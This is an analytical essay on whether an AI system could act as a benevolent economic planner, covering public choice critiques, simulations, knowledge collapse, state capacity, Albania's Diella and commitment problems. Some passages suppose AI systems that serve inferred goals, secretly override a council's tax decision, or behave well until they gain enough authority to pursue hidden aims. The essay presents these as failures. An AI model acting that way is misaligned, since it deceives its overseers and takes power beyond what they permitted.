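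Gmeiner and Harper's arguments from public choice are stronger. Somebody has to translate political goals into an objective that a computer can maximise, which would give programmers power that elected officials could not easily check. The people who control the flow of data would have power too. Managers might misreport their output to attract resources. Gmeiner and Harper expect more of this in a planned economy, because a person who cannot profit by starting a business may still profit by deceiving the planner. Even a system free of deception might infer what officials "really want" from how they adjust its recommendations, and begin to serve that instead of its stated objective.

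They argue that innovation would also suffer, because a planning system needs to detect departures from the plan, and an entrepreneur trying something new would look like one. Their own account of China suggests a partial remedy. Chinese firms "grew out of the plan" by meeting the state's targets and then selling any surplus on the market. An AI planner could leave similar room for experiments, but it would then depend on markets for part of its knowledge.

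Gmeiner and Harper propose to judge an AI planner by whether its incentives are indistinguishable from those that market prices create. By that standard, a planner can match a market but never improve on it. This is too restrictive. In the smoke example, untaxed factories emit twice as much as they should, so a planner could improve on the market. A fairer comparison would measure W under both arrangements, with the same resources and the same chance to learn about the economy.

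### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

Fernández Salguero (2026) attempted a comparison of this kind by computer in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, a single-author study of invented economies that uses no data from a real one. Each economy has 150 sectors and 140 firms. He scored each outcome with a loss that combines eleven items, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, and varied their weights.

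The planner's estimates of what consumers want are off by about 3% on average. It calculates how much to produce from an input–output matrix, a table of how much of each good it takes to make every other good. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes a fifth of a tonne of steel. To deliver 90 tonnes of steel to consumers, the economy must produce 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, because mining the coal uses up 10 tonnes of steel. The planner solves the same problem for all 150 sectors at once. In the market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds, and prices rise where goods are scarce.

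The planner's mean loss over ten simulated economies was 0.102, compared with 0.307 for the market and 0.268 for a version of the market with stronger protection against shortages. The planner also won in each of a hundred further economies.

Fernández Salguero explains why this does not show that planning is better. Only the planner uses the production matrix. Firms in the market do not buy inputs from one another or respond to the needs of the firms they supply. The program also assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets them switch sectors or new firms enter. In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors (about 41%) have no firms, although small fixed allowances provide some supply there. More simulations would not correct this, because every simulated economy has the same flaw.

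Other rules also help the planner. The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, whatever the planner does, and directs extra output to essential goods, which count heavily in the score. It also compares total output with consumers' demand. In the steel example, it would count all 100 tonnes as available to consumers, although 10 of them were used to mine coal.

The program solved a system of 2,600 sectors in under a hundredth of a second, so calculation on this scale is no longer an obstacle. But the planner received the true matrix, the true capacity of every sector and a summary of local information without collecting any of it. A test of Hayek's argument would have to distribute those facts among firms and households, some of whom would gain by concealing them. Fernández Salguero recommends such a redesign, along with a market in which firms can enter empty sectors.

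### How accurate advice could erode knowledge

If an AI system told every stoker how much coal to burn, fewer people would need to learn to judge a boiler by its sound. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the long-run effects of relying on AI in this way. In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge of how bonds and shares work, and also needs to know her own plans and tolerance for risk. Each kind is more useful to someone who has the other.

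People acquire knowledge of a particular case and general knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about the patient and may also learn something that helps other doctors, but she has little reason to count that benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make. If an AI system gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less need to work through the diagnosis herself. She makes a better decision today but adds less to the general knowledge that everyone, including the AI system, will rely on later.

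*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reduces the mechanism to a simple equation in which some shared knowledge goes out of date each year and human effort adds more. Suppose a tenth is lost each year and full effort adds 10 units, so the stock settles at 100. If good advice leads people to halve their effort, the stock will fall towards 50. It will still be at 67 after ten years, and the advice may look like a clear success for much of that time.

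In the full model the decline can reinforce itself, because people get less out of their own effort when there is less general knowledge, and so they make less effort. If their effort responds strongly enough, the economy can either settle at a high level of knowledge or collapse to none. More accurate AI makes the collapse more likely, and above some level of accuracy it becomes inevitable.

Welfare can therefore rise with accuracy at first and then fall. Suppose advice of accuracy k, on a scale from 0 to 1, brings a direct benefit of 60k but eventually destroys 100k² units of shared knowledge, each worth half a unit of welfare. The net gain, 60k − 50k², peaks at 18 when k is 0.6 and falls to 10 when advice is perfect. Acemoglu and colleagues show that deliberately making the advice less accurate could then raise welfare. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper describes a temporary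 moratorium to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps.

The strongest evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report that questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They point out that programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company records. People may also use the time they save to work on harder problems and so add to public knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi stress that collapse occurs only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and the original paper does not estimate how sharply they do.

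Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each group of people is identical and makes one choice about effort, so nobody older can pass on what they know. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI systems that generate new data without human help. In that case knowledge never falls to zero, and their other conclusions hold as long as the data are an imperfect substitute for human learning. Their argument is therefore weakest in fields where AI can make discoveries by itself.

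The model implies that a planner should not treat knowledge as something AI can collect once and keep. A benevolent planner would have a reason, which individuals lack, to protect shared knowledge, and it might pay people to go on learning or hold back some advice. To decide how much advice to hold back, it would need to measure how people's effort responds, because no existing record of human knowledge contains that information.

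### How good a world model would have to be

Berdoz and Wattenhofer ask how much knowledge the planner would need. Their planner has a world model that gives a probability to each possible result of an action, and it cannot experiment on society to improve the model. They prove that if the model is accurate enough, the planner can choose policies that come within a specified distance of the highest attainable welfare.

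They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the true probability of an outcome and p̂ is the probability the model gives it, the divergence is:

> D = Σ p ln(p / p̂)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. D is zero if the model is exactly right. If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 51%, D is about 0.0002. If the model gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen, D is infinite.

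The theorem says that a near-optimal policy exists if, for every state of society and every available action, D is below:

> e²(1 − g)⁶ / (8U²)

Here e is the loss of welfare that people will tolerate, and U is the gap between the best and worst possible welfare in a single period. The discount factor g is the weight given to welfare in the next period relative to welfare now.

If we ignore sampling error, the formula comes from requiring the planner's maximum loss to be less than e. The value of everything from the next period onwards can vary by at most U/(1 − g), so an error of D can distort the planner's estimate of that value by at most √(2D) × U/(1 − g). Looking many periods ahead can multiply this distortion by up to 1/(1 − g). A planner that always takes the action with the best estimate can then lose up to 2/(1 − g) times the resulting error. The maximum loss is therefore √(8D) ×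 U/(1 − g)³.

Suppose U is 1 and people will tolerate losing 5% of the total range of welfare over all periods, U/(1 − g).

| Discount factor g | Total range of welfare | Tolerated loss e | Largest allowed D | Allowed error about a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | About 2 in a billion | 0.003 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | About 2 in 100,000 | 0.3 percentage points |

The more the planner cares about the future, the more accurate its model has to be. If a period is a year, a discount factor of 0.95 gives welfare 14 years from now about half the weight of welfare today. A factor of 0.5 gives next year's welfare half the weight of today's, which few people would want from a government. Even with that factor, the model that gave heads a 51% chance would be about ten times too inaccurate.

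A planner may need a much less accurate model than these figures suggest, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the proof allows for the worst case at every step. A cruder model may still rank the available actions correctly. If one policy is worth 10 and another 5, a planner that misjudges each by up to 2 will pick the better one. A planner that can adjust its policy as it goes may need even less accuracy, as in Baumol and Oates's scheme for reaching a pollution standard.

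Besides a good model, the theorem requires a survey in which the planner asks a random sample of people about possible futures to estimate how satisfied everyone would be. If W is the plain average of everyone's satisfaction, the sample need not keep growing with the population. But if W depends only on the worst-off person, a survey of half the population may have as much as a 50% chance of missing that person. The proof also assumes that people answer truthfully, although they might exaggerate if they expected the planner to act on their answers.

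Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that their procedure requires a lot of computation. With two possible actions and a discount factor of 0.5, the sample sizes in their proof imply more than 10⁶⁰ simulated steps for a single decision, even with a perfect world model. They hope later work will find a more efficient method, but they see no similar remedy for inaccurate models. In most realistic settings, current knowledge limits how accurate a model can be, and so how small a loss anyone can guarantee. They think such policies are unlikely to serve as a primary tool for social decisions, because the planner would be maximising "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

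They also point out that nobody can measure the model's error exactly without already knowing the true probabilities. A cautious estimate could replace the exact measurement, but the condition covers every action open to the planner, including policies that no government has tried. Lucas's warning about relying on past data applies to those policies.

The proof does not depend on the planner being benevolent. If the planner were a Leviathan government that maximized tax revenue instead of welfare, the same theorem would give the accuracy its model needed.

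## The power to carry out a policy

Even if a planner wants the right amount of smoke in the air and knows which tax would achieve it, a legislature still has to pass the tax, inspectors have to measure the smoke, and the factories have to pay. The textbook planner can skip these steps because it is assumed to have the capacity to carry out its policy. A real planner can take far fewer actions.

### The parts of capacity

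Legal authority is the right to make decisions that bind other people. If the town council has no right to regulate smoke, the factories can ignore its bills. Instruments are the particular taxes, transfers and orders available. A council might have authority over the town's air but only be able to order filters, because no tax on smoke exists. Administration is the staff, records and equipment that turn a decision into inspections, bills and payments. Compliance is how everybody else responds, such as by paying, appealing or waiting until dark to release smoke.

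A weakness in any part limits what the others can achieve. Let L be the highest tax that the law allows, m the share of smoke that inspectors measure, and c the share of each bill that the factories pay. The rate they actually face is:

> r = L × m × c

In the smoke example, the factories paid only 60% of a $50 tax. That could happen if inspectors measured 80% of the smoke and the factories paid three-quarters of each bill. Perfect measurement alone would raise the effective rate from $30 to $37.50 and cut the loss from 400 to about 156. Full payment alone would raise the rate to $40 and cut the loss to 100. But if the law set L at zero, improving measurement and payment would not reduce the loss.

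### Why a dictator needs supporters

Even dictators depend on backers, so they lack the full power that the textbook gives the planner. Holcombe takes the point about backers from 2003 works by William Niskanen and by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. He adds that dictators usually need a narrower group of backers than democratic leaders do.

The number of backers a ruler needs affects his policy. Suppose he has $1,000 and can either build a sewer worth $5 to every citizen or divide the money among his backers. If he needs 50 backers, each would get $20 and prefer the cash, but if he needs 500, each would get only $2 and prefer the sewer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders who depend on a small group tend to pay its members privately, while those who depend on a large group tend to provide things everyone can use. Even a kind ruler with 50 backers may be unable to build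 the sewer, because a rival could offer those backers $20 each.

The same dependence can limit a pollution tax. The factory owners in the smoke example make $5,000 a day from emitting when there is no tax, but would keep only $1,250 under the ideal tax of $50 a tonne. If the ruler needs their support and they will back a rival unless they keep at least $3,200, the highest tax he can charge is $20 a tonne. Emissions will then be 80 tonnes a day and the loss $900, even if he cares only about welfare and knows all the facts.

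He could do better if he could return some of the revenue to the owners. A tax of $50 brings in $2,500, so he could give them a fixed payment of $1,950 and still have $550 left. As long as the payment did not depend on how much they emitted, they would cut emissions to 50 tonnes and the loss would disappear. The policy instruments available to the ruler therefore determine whether his dependence on the owners lowers welfare.

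### State capacity as an investment

Economists use the term "state capacity" for a government's ability to raise taxes, enforce laws and deliver services. In papers from 2009 and 2010, Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson model it as something governments have to build. A government can tax only as much as its predecessors' investment in tax offices and records allows, and it decides how much to invest without knowing who will be in power to use what it builds.

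Suppose a government can spend 10 on a tax office that will raise an extra 30 for whoever governs next. Its supporters gain nothing from the money if their opponents win and spend it on themselves. If the government has an even chance of staying in power, the office is worth 15 to its supporters, so the government will build it. If the chance is only one in five, the office is worth 6, and the government won't build it. But if half the money would pay for something both sides want, such as defence, the office is worth 18 even at a one-in-five chance.

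Besley and Persson find that political stability and shared needs such as defence encourage governments to invest. A benevolent government would build the tax office in every case, because it would also count the benefit to its opponents' supporters. A benevolent planner may therefore inherit a weak administration because earlier governments did not share its motives, and better motives would not give it a working tax office straight away.

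Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (*Building State Capacity*, 2016) mention two further reasons why politicians may invest too little in state capacity. Politicians may expect the benefits to arrive after they leave office, and they can often win more votes with a programme for a particular group than with an administration that serves everyone.

### Separating weak administration from bad motives

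When a public body pays too much for a desk, the official who bought it may have taken a bribe or may be bad at purchasing. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, tried to measure how much each explanation matters. They call waste "active" if the decision-maker benefits from it and "passive" if not. They studied what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods and found that some consistently paid more than others for equivalent items.

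High prices alone do not show which kind of waste is involved, but Italy had a national procurement agency from which public bodies could buy instead of using their traditional suppliers. Prat, Bandiera and Valletti's working paper *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* uses these bodies' choices to infer motives. Suppose an office pays €120 for a desk that the agency offers at €105. An official who gets €15 back from the supplier has reason to stay with it, while one who overpays because of red tape has reason to switch. If the offices that pay the most are also the most likely to switch, most of the waste is probably passive.

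Bandiera and colleagues estimated that passive waste made up 83% of the total waste in these purchases. By that estimate, stopping every official from profiting would have removed at most 17% of the waste. Passive waste could include both officials who do not know what others pay and officials who cannot be bothered to find out, so the 83% is not all a failure of capacity. The split might also be different for a bridge or a software system, where the right price is harder to determine and a bribe is therefore easier to hide.

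Muralidharan and colleagues studied a case in which theft was a large part of the problem. India's rural employment scheme guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, local officials recorded who had worked, and wages passed through several levels of government before reaching workers' post office accounts. A worker who had earned 100 rupees might be recorded as having earned 150 and receive only 90. The official would take 50 from the government and 10 from the worker.

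The state introduced "Smartcards" linked to workers' fingerprints and to new bank accounts. To collect wages, a worker inserted the card into a machine and scanned a finger that the machine chose at random. Banks took over the payments, and their contractors hired women in each village to hand out the cash. The researchers assigned 112 subdistricts by lottery to get the new system first and 45 to get it last, with 139 in between. They could then compare the first group with the last, which got the system over two years later.

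Workers in the first group spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment and got their money 6 to 10 days sooner. Their households' earnings from the scheme rose by 24%, although the government spent no more on it. Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that the share of money lost before it reached workers fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. The reduction was worth $38.5 million a year, more than nine times the cost of the new system.

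This didn't require making local officials more honest. Before, officials could easily claim wages for people who had done no work, but now those people had to collect the money in person. The share of households that got work rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%. Muralidharan and colleagues think officials responded to the new checks by providing more real work to match the wages they claimed.

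The change of organisation seems to have made payments faster, and the cards seem to have reduced theft. Payments became faster throughout the villages that switched to the new system, even for workers without a card, but theft fell only among workers who had one. The lottery did not decide which workers within a village got cards, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main results.

Building the new system also took capacity that the state already had. After two years, only about half of payments in the first group used the cards. Local officials who had profited from the old arrangements tried to influence who would hand out the cash, or complained of problems to delay the change. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* notes that Andhra Pradesh had a stronger administration than many other Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project. Muralidharan and colleagues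 cite another Indian trial, in which a charity's scheme for monitoring nurses failed after the government took it over, because people who stood to lose from it undermined it.

### More inspections and little less pollution

Adding staff or inspections may achieve little if the administration does not know where to use them. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at some factories, and required it to assign the extra inspections at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by the research network J-PAL.

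The regulator carried out the extra work. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that the chosen plants were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet the plants complied only slightly more than before.

The extra inspections probably went to the wrong plants. When the regulator made its own choices, it visited half of the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to pollute the most. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment and a model of how plants and inspectors behave to estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. If 100 chosen inspections cut pollution by 300 tonnes, doubling the number of inspections by adding 100 random ones would cut it by only another 100 tonnes.

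The trial therefore increased the regulator's capacity to inspect but prevented it from using what it knew to choose which plants received the extra visits. The result fits Hayek's argument about local knowledge, since much of the value of an inspection came from knowing which plant to visit. Letting inspectors choose also requires some trust in their motives, because a corrupt regulator could avoid its friends' factories.

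The regulator's own information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI system that could identify the dirtiest plants might help a great deal, because the regulator already had the authority and staff to inspect them.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's AI minister, the best-known attempt to give an AI system a place in government, shows that a title can bring little authority. In January 2025, Albania launched Diella, a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents through the government's website. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would become a minister. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), its main task would be to keep public tenders free of corruption by judging each bid independently. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that Rama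 said it would manage and award all public tenders. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

Two presidential decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", but according to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), they did not appoint the system, Diella, to the cabinet. Diella had no staff, budget or building. Its avatar appeared on two large screens in parliament in a recorded video, in which it disclaimed any personal ambitions or interests. Even if that disclaimer were enough to guarantee its motives, it would not have enabled Diella to award a contract.

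A year later, Diella's role in tenders remained unclear. The head of the public procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). In the Media and Information Agency's undated statement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister gave autumn of the following year as the target for using AI in procurement.

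Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built and runs Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society. In December 2025, the authorities put its director general and her deputy under house arrest, as Tirana Times' *Case Involving Critical State Infrastructure* (2025) reports. Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged tenders, and allege that the group obtained contracts worth tens of millions of euros in exchange for bribes. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing. But the system depends on people to run it and supply its data. If those people were corrupt, they could alter the bids it received, and even a program that worked correctly could then recommend the wrong bidder.

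Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. It ruled mainly on technical grounds, finding that the decrees laid down no general rules for it to review and that this group of members had no standing to bring a dispute over who holds which powers. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

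The court also described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no ability to act independently. It wrote that using a technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official who holds the power remains responsible for anything done through the system. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court required human supervision and a way to suspend the system if its data might be compromised.

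### What AI adds to each part of capacity

AI can help most directly with administration. Suppose a public tender takes 100 days, and officials spend 20 of them reading the bids. A system that read the bids in one day would shorten the process to 81 days, and it might also spot suspicious patterns that tired officials would miss. But if somebody had written the requirements so that only one firm could meet them, that firm would still win, 19 days sooner.

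Better administration can also make new policy instruments practical. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that a secure way of paying people could let a government replace subsidies on particular goods with equivalent cash transfers. With reliable automatic measurements, a town that could previously only check whether factories had installed filters might be able to tax their smoke, though a legislature would still have to approve the tax.

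AI's effect on compliance depends on why people disobey. AI can help if factories underpay because inspectors miss some of their smoke. If they refuse to pay accurate bills, the government needs courts and officials willing to act against them. In the town where inspectors measured 80% of the smoke and factories paid three-quarters of each bill, perfect AI monitoring would still leave the effective tax at $37.50.

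An AI system might also persuade people to comply or advise officials on how to build a coalition for a policy. Either could increase a planner's power without a change in the law. But the planner's opponents could use AI too. A factory owner with a good AI lawyer, for example, might appeal more of the bills.

### Why an aligned system would accept limits

The textbook planner can act without permission, but AI developers intend their systems to work within limits that people set. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tell them to stay within the scope of action that people have agreed to and not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut them down. Under it, a model may object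 to an instruction or decline to take part, but it should not use deception or sabotage to get its way.

A system that followed these rules could not behave like the textbook planner. Suppose it knows that the smoke tax should be $50, but the council insists on $20. It can explain that this will cause a loss of 900 and show the council its calculations, but it cannot secretly send out bills for $50. In the planner's notation, A contains only the actions that the overseers permit, and they can remove actions from it later.

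Anthropic's constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. The stated reason is that someone with obedient AI would no longer need soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to be able to refuse, as they could.

An AI system's duties to accept correction and to refuse to help seize power can conflict when the person giving it orders is trying to seize power. Anthropic's answer is that Claude should stop helping but not resist being shut down or retrained. The usurper would lose the system's labour, but could turn it off and look for a more obedient one. The rule therefore works best when the usurper cannot easily find a substitute.

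These documents describe what the developers want, and a model may not follow them reliably. If it did follow them, its good behaviour would limit its power. A system that took control of the tax office whenever the council made a mistake would have more capacity, but it would lack a central part of what its developers mean by alignment.

### Giving a trusted system more authority

One objection is that these limits need not be permanent. People give an experienced surgeon or judge more freedom than a trainee, and they could do the same for an AI system with a good record. Anthropic's constitution says the company expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. On this view, close supervision reflects how little people can yet verify about AI systems, and it becomes wasteful once they can verify more.

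A simple calculation shows when less supervision would make sense. Suppose each good proposal from an AI system is worth 10 and each harmful one costs H. Human reviewers block 90% of the harmful proposals, but they also block 20% of the good ones by mistake. If a share b of the proposals are harmful, review is worthwhile when:

> 0.9 × b × H > 0.2 × (1 − b) × 10

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the value of the good proposals it blocks. The table gives the share of harmful proposals below which dropping the review would be better. It also gives the number of consecutive harmless proposals that people should want to see before dropping it. A system with exactly that share of harmful proposals would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a record.

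| Cost of a harmful proposal (H) | Drop review if the harmful share is below | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 15 proposals |
| 100 | 2.2% | 137 proposals |
| 1,000 | 0.22% | 1,350 proposals |

By this reasoning, a system could soon be allowed to schedule street cleaning on its own, but it would need a much longer track record before it could set taxes that way. Reviewing every decision forever would also be a mistake, because reviewers sometimes reject good proposals.

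The calculation assumes that later decisions resemble earlier ones and that people can tell afterwards which proposals were harmful. Both assumptions are weakest for large policies. Governments adopt these too rarely to observe, for example, 1,350 tax reforms, and the effects may take decades to appear. A system with hidden aims might also behave well until it has enough authority to pursue them, so evidence about how it works internally would be more useful than a longer track record.

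Rama has moved towards a version of this approach in Albania. In November 2026, he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he said people would be able to check the process by hand, and that he expected them to start trusting the results once losing bidders had spent some time inspecting every page. That seems a better way to earn trust than promising that the system is incorruptible, but it works only if the bidders can see the original data and somebody independent can overturn a bad award.

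A good record would also not give a system legal authority. If the Albanian court is right that using a technology cannot transfer a public power, a system that evaluated ten thousand tenders perfectly would still only advise the official who signed the contract. It would have great influence in practice if the official approved every recommendation without reading it. But legislators would have to change the law to give it legal authority, and decide who answers for its mistakes.

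If people gave an AI system the authority to carry out policy but kept the right to withdraw it, the system would remain a powerful official under somebody else's control. If they gave up that right, the system would come much closer to the textbook planner, but nobody could lawfully overrule it if its good record turned out to be misleading.

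## Why a benevolent and informed planner must also bind itself

Suppose some families own meadows beside a river. Living there would be worth $4 million more to them than living elsewhere, but floods would do $10 million of damage unless the town built a levee for $6 million. The best outcome is for nobody to build houses there, so the town announces that it will not protect any. If the families build anyway, a council that cares about welfare will spend $6 million to prevent $10 million of damage. The families can work this out, so they build, and W falls by $2 million.

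The council wanted the best for everyone, knew all the facts and had the power to decide whether to build. But it lacked commitment, the power to bind its own future choices. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, where the policy that is best to announce is no longer the best to carry out once people have acted on the announcement.

Before Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), there seemed to be little reason to bind a good planner. As *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains, a planner who was free to choose could always do whatever a rule would have required. Friedman had argued for rules in 1948 because governments do not know when their policies will take effect or how strongly. Kydland and Prescott assumed that the planner knows both, and one of their examples was a flood plain.

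To see what goes wrong, let x be what people do today and p the policy that the planner will carry out tomorrow. If the planner could fix p in advance, it would choose the p at which:

> ∂W/∂p + (∂x/∂p) × (∂W/∂x) = 0

The term ∂W/∂p is the effect of the policy on welfare, given what people have already done. The rest is how much expecting the policy changes people's behaviour, multiplied by how much a change in behaviour affects welfare. A planner that chooses p tomorrow leaves that part out, because x is already fixed by then. Leaving it out is harmless only if expectations do not affect behaviour, or if a small change in behaviour would not affect welfare.

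The planner considers every future effect of its choice, so the problem is not short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should follow rules, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". The problem also does not require citizens to disagree with one another. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) found it surprising that the problem can arise even in a society of identical households.

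People already accept this reasoning in some areas, such as patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but few would propose cancelling each patent as soon as the inventor had finished the work.

### Taxing capital that people have already built

A government that needs money for hospitals can tax wages or the income from machinery. A high tax on machinery discourages people from saving and building machines, so the best plan made in advance usually spreads the burden over both. But once the machines exist, a tax cannot reduce their number, while a tax on wages still discourages work. A benevolent government will therefore shift the burden to machinery. If everyone owns some machines and earns some wages, the change even benefits the people who pay the tax.

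When a benevolent planner breaks a promise for people's own good, they benefit only if they did not expect it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) works through a case in which the government needs more money than it can raise by taxing capital. If it cannot commit to a tax rate in advance, it will take all the income from capital. Savers foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise all the money from wages, and people are worse off than if it had bound itself.

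The classic treatment is Fischer's *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government* (1980). The government in the title has a benevolent reason to dissemble, because it could help its citizens by promising a low tax on capital and later charging a high one. The UC Davis lecture slides *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency* compare three versions of the economy, with lump-sum taxes, with ordinary taxes and commitment, and with ordinary taxes but no commitment. The slides solve the version without commitment by starting with the tax the government would choose once the capital exists, then finding a tax rate that people would both expect and get.

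Kydland and Prescott saw the same problem in the energy policy of the 1970s. A tax on oil companies' "excessive" profits could not affect past investment, as its supporters correctly argued, but companies that expected such taxes would look for less new oil. Similarly, a majority of workers might choose a constitution that stopped them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because capitalists would save more if their wealth were safe, and the extra capital would raise wages.

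### An inflation example

Firms and workers often agree on wages before they know how much prices will rise. If prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. If prices rise as expected, employment stays at its normal level.

In the following example, which is illustrative and comes from no study, a benevolent planner controls inflation. Some distortion, such as a tax on jobs, keeps normal employment 2 points below the best level. Each point of unexpected inflation raises employment by one point. If inflation is π and people expected πᵉ, society's loss is:

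> loss = ½π² + ½(π − πᵉ − 2)²

If the planner promises zero inflation and keeps its word, the loss is 2. But once people have believed the promise and set their wages, inflation of 1% would cut the loss to 1. The planner cares about welfare, so it breaks its promise. The next time, people expect 1%, and the planner's best choice is 1.5%. If they expect 1.5%, it chooses 1.75%. This continues until people expect 2% and the planner has no reason to go higher.

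| | Inflation | Employment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 2% | Normal | 4 |
| A believed promise of zero, then broken | 1% | 1 point above normal | 1 |
| Commitment to zero | 0% | Normal | 2 |
| First-best, with the distortion removed | 0% | 2 points above normal | 0 |

A planner that cannot commit to low inflation ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that policymakers who care more about unemployment get higher inflation but no lower unemployment. This may help explain why inflation stayed high in many countries during the 1970s even though governments kept promising to reduce it. Rising oil prices also contributed, so the decade is not a clean test of the theory.

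### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

One remedy is to let inflation be set by a central banker who puts more weight on stable inflation than society does. Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can gain from this. In the example, a banker who gives inflation twice society's weight would choose 1% instead of 2%. Employment would still be normal, and society's loss, measured with its own weights, would fall from 4 to 2.5.

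If nothing unexpected ever happened, the best central banker would care only about inflation. But a planner sometimes needs to respond to events. Suppose that after people have set their wages, a shock is equally likely to cut employment by 4 points or raise it by 4. If it cuts employment, a little inflation would reduce the job losses, and a banker who refuses to allow any would leave more people out of work.

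| Who sets inflation, and how | Average loss without shocks | Average loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with society's weights and no commitment | 4 | 8 |
| Banker with twice society's weight on inflation | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Banker with ten times society's weight on inflation | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Binding promise of zero inflation | 2 | 10 |
| Binding promise of 2% after a bad shock and −2% after a good one | 2 | 6 |

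With these shocks, promising zero inflation is worse than making no commitment, but it would be better if the shocks were smaller than about 2.8 points. The ideal central banker gives inflation slightly less than twice the weight society does, which fits Rogoff's conclusion that the weight should be higher than society's but not unlimited.

Rogoff's result shows that the welfare function W is not always the best objective to give a planner that cannot bind itself. Not every departure from W helps, since a banker who cared less about inflation than society does would make things worse. Appointing a banker who cares more about inflation works only if society can commit to not dismissing the banker whenever a little inflation looks attractive.

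Many countries have tried to make that commitment by law. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this research when they reformed their central banks, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The Academy also cites studies supporting the prediction that such reforms can lower inflation without raising average unemployment. But a country whose voters strongly dislike inflation might both protect its central bank and have low inflation anyway, so comparing countries cannot establish how much the law contributes.

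The promise that depends on the shock does best in the table, but it works only if people can see which shock has occurred. If the planner alone could see the shock, and the promise covered shocks of every size, the planner would gain by describing each one as 2 points worse than it was. People would come to expect the extra inflation. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, study how much freedom to give an authority with this kind of private information. In earlier examples mayors and factory owners misreported facts to the planner, but here the planner has reason to mislead the public even though it is benevolent.

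### Help that a kind person cannot refuse

Buchanan, who had mocked economists for advising a benevolent despot, described a related difficulty for benevolent people. In his 1975 essay "The Samaritan's Dilemma", which ProMarket recounts, a Samaritan gives a man money, hoping he will find work, but he takes it and does not work. She could refuse to help until he worked, but then she would have to watch him go hungry.

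A family can have the same problem. In an example from UC Davis, a parent wants a son to get a job but will pay for his education either way. The son knows this, so he does not get a job.

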